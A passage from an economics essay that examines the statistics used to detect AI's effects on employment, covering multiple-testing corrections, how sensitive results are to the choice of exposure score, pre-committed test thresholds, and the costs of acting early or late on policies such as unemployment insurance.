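A simple correction divides the 5 percent false-alarm rate among the 30 tests, but this makes real effects easier to miss. The critical value rises from 1.96 to 3.14 standard errors, and the minimum detectable effect rises from 2.8 to almost 4. For the unemployment gap, the minimum detectable effect rises from about 0.5 to 0.7 points.

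The 14 percent drop in hiring of young workers that Massenkoff and McCrory found was barely significant and would fail this correction. *AI and jobs, again*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, questioned the early ADP result on related grounds, since there was no obvious reason why AI should affect only recent graduates. An effect that appears in one subgroup deserves a lower prior probability if there was no reason to expect it there beforehand.

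Multiple testing is a poor explanation for the current ADP gap, though. Before the adjustment for education, the gap is about five standard errors from zero, far beyond the corrected cutoff. Researchers who later looked for the same pattern in government wage records were also testing a group that others had already identified. The pattern is plausible too, because when an employer stops hiring, its youngest group shrinks first. The remaining doubt is about what caused the gap.

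The choice of exposure score can matter even more than the choice of group. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) rebuilt Massenkoff and McCrory's score ten times, changing only the chat records behind it, and used each version in the same analysis of employment from 2015 to 2024. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered employment by 0.12 percentage points with the earliest records from Claude's consumer service and by 0.22 points with the latest. Replacing consumer records with business customers' records from the same release reversed the sign of the effect every time.

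Yin and Ogut attribute this to differences in who uses each service. Computer and mathematical workers hold 3.4 percent of US jobs but account for 32 percent of consumer Claude conversations and 52 percent of business ones. Weighting occupations by their employment shrank the estimate based on Claude records by 93 percent, leaving it indistinguishable from zero. The estimate based on Microsoft Copilot shrank by 42 percent and remained significant.

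These results also affect how much comfort to take from agreement between scores. Eckhardt and Goldschlag give their findings added weight because they are consistent across five measures of exposure. Agreement does reduce the worry that they picked a convenient score. But if the five estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with one another, they would contain only as much information as

5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

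independent estimates. They also use the same survey respondents, so an unusual sample would affect all five.

Researchers also have freedom in how they weight and adjust the data. In Bertamini and colleagues' comparison of European countries, the negative link between AI hiring and employment growth was 0.47 percentage points. It grew to 0.89 points and was highly significant when countries were weighted by employment, but shrank to 0.34 points and was not significant when each country was allowed its own trend. A researcher who reported only one of these versions could have announced either a clear effect or a null result.

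### Thresholds fixed in advance

Analysts can limit these problems by choosing the group, score, outcome and cutoff before they see the data. Massenkoff and McCrory published their method partly because they hoped that one chosen before large effects emerge would be more reliable than one devised afterward. Meng and Chen chose which occupations to include after seeing their results, but have now committed to the same occupations for later releases.

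A useful plan would also fix the dates of the tests. Suppose an analyst tests the unemployment gap twice a year, each time using only the latest six months, and wants no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over the year. Each test can use 2.5 percent, which raises the critical value to 2.24. With the six-month standard error of about 0.47 points,

minimum detectable effect = (2.24 + 0.84) × 0.47 ≈ 1.4 points,

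compared with 1.3 points for a single test. The second test adds little to the smallest detectable effect, and the analyst can spot a new shock up to six months sooner.

The plan should state which results would be reassuring and which would be alarming. In Brookings' report on the Yale index, the researchers explained that if AI were automating jobs at scale, they would expect fewer people in the affected occupations. Finding no such decline would therefore be evidence against automation at that scale. A stronger prediction would specify how large the decline should be and by when.

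Fixing a threshold in advance does not improve the underlying data. An exposure score chosen in 2023 may miss jobs that AI agents affect in 2027, but updating it would reopen a choice the plan had settled. Analysts could keep the original score for the planned test and publish results with newer scores separately.

### The costs of a false alarm and a late one

The null findings are reassuring about the present in an important respect. The unemployment rate was half a percentage point lower in November 2026 than a year earlier, and a large, lasting gap between exposed and unexposed workers would probably have been visible. SIEPR reasonably concludes that AI's effect on total employment is probably small right now, though it may have hurt recent graduates. SIEPR does not extend this conclusion to the future.

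Others worry that by the time the evidence is significant, it will be too late to prepare. Axios described a scenario in which employers replace workers almost overnight and the public realizes only afterward. Yank-Jacobs reports that the economist Alex Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more real-time economic data. On the path where AI-caused unemployment doubles every six months, about 800,000 more people would be unemployed when the rise first became detectable in the CPS. If the government then waited a year for economists to agree on the cause, the number would reach about 3.2 million.

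Neither view settles when to act, because that depends on costs as well as probabilities. If *p* is the probability of a shock, acting early is worthwhile when

*p* × (benefit of acting early if the shock is real) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of acting if it is not).

For a precaution to be worth taking, its benefit must be more than nine times its cost if the probability is 10 percent, and more than 99 times if it is 1 percent. The formula does not include statistical significance, so a cheap precaution can be worth taking after a null result, and a significant result does not necessarily justify an expensive one.

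Modernizing unemployment insurance systems is one cheap precaution. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) notes that many states use old systems that took months to deliver emergency extensions in the pandemic. Better systems would help in any recession, so little of the money would be wasted if no AI shock came. Anthropic also proposes investment accounts for workers, which it says must start before disruption is visible because they take years to grow. That argument is weaker, since slow-growing accounts would do little for someone who lost a job soon.

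Other measures would do more harm if the alarm proved false. Tax credits for companies that keep their workers can prop up unproductive firms, as Anthropic acknowledges. Slowing the rollout of AI would delay its benefits, and Anthropic would support rules to manage the pace only if disruption reached the scale of 10 percent unemployment. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* describes both the risk that policymakers could be unprepared for disruption and the risk that shortages of skilled workers could slow AI adoption and growth. A false alarm could worsen those shortages if it led a government to discourage people from training for exposed jobs.

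Automatic triggers avoid some of the delay. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes support that expands when AI-driven disruption passes defined thresholds. Taken literally, this would require someone to establish that AI caused the disruption. Anthropic would mainly use the unemployment rate, which removes the need to establish a cause, but support could come late. On the six-month doubling path, a benefit extension that waited for 10 percent unemployment would begin 22 months after the CPS had probably revealed the rise.

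The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends relying on unemployment insurance because it already exists in every state and can respond to many kinds of shock. If benefits expanded whenever unemployment rose by a set amount, a worker displaced by AI would get help at the same time as one displaced by higher interest rates. A false alarm about AI would matter much less, because the extra benefits would still go to people who were out of work. But unemployment insurance would leave out graduates who had never been hired.
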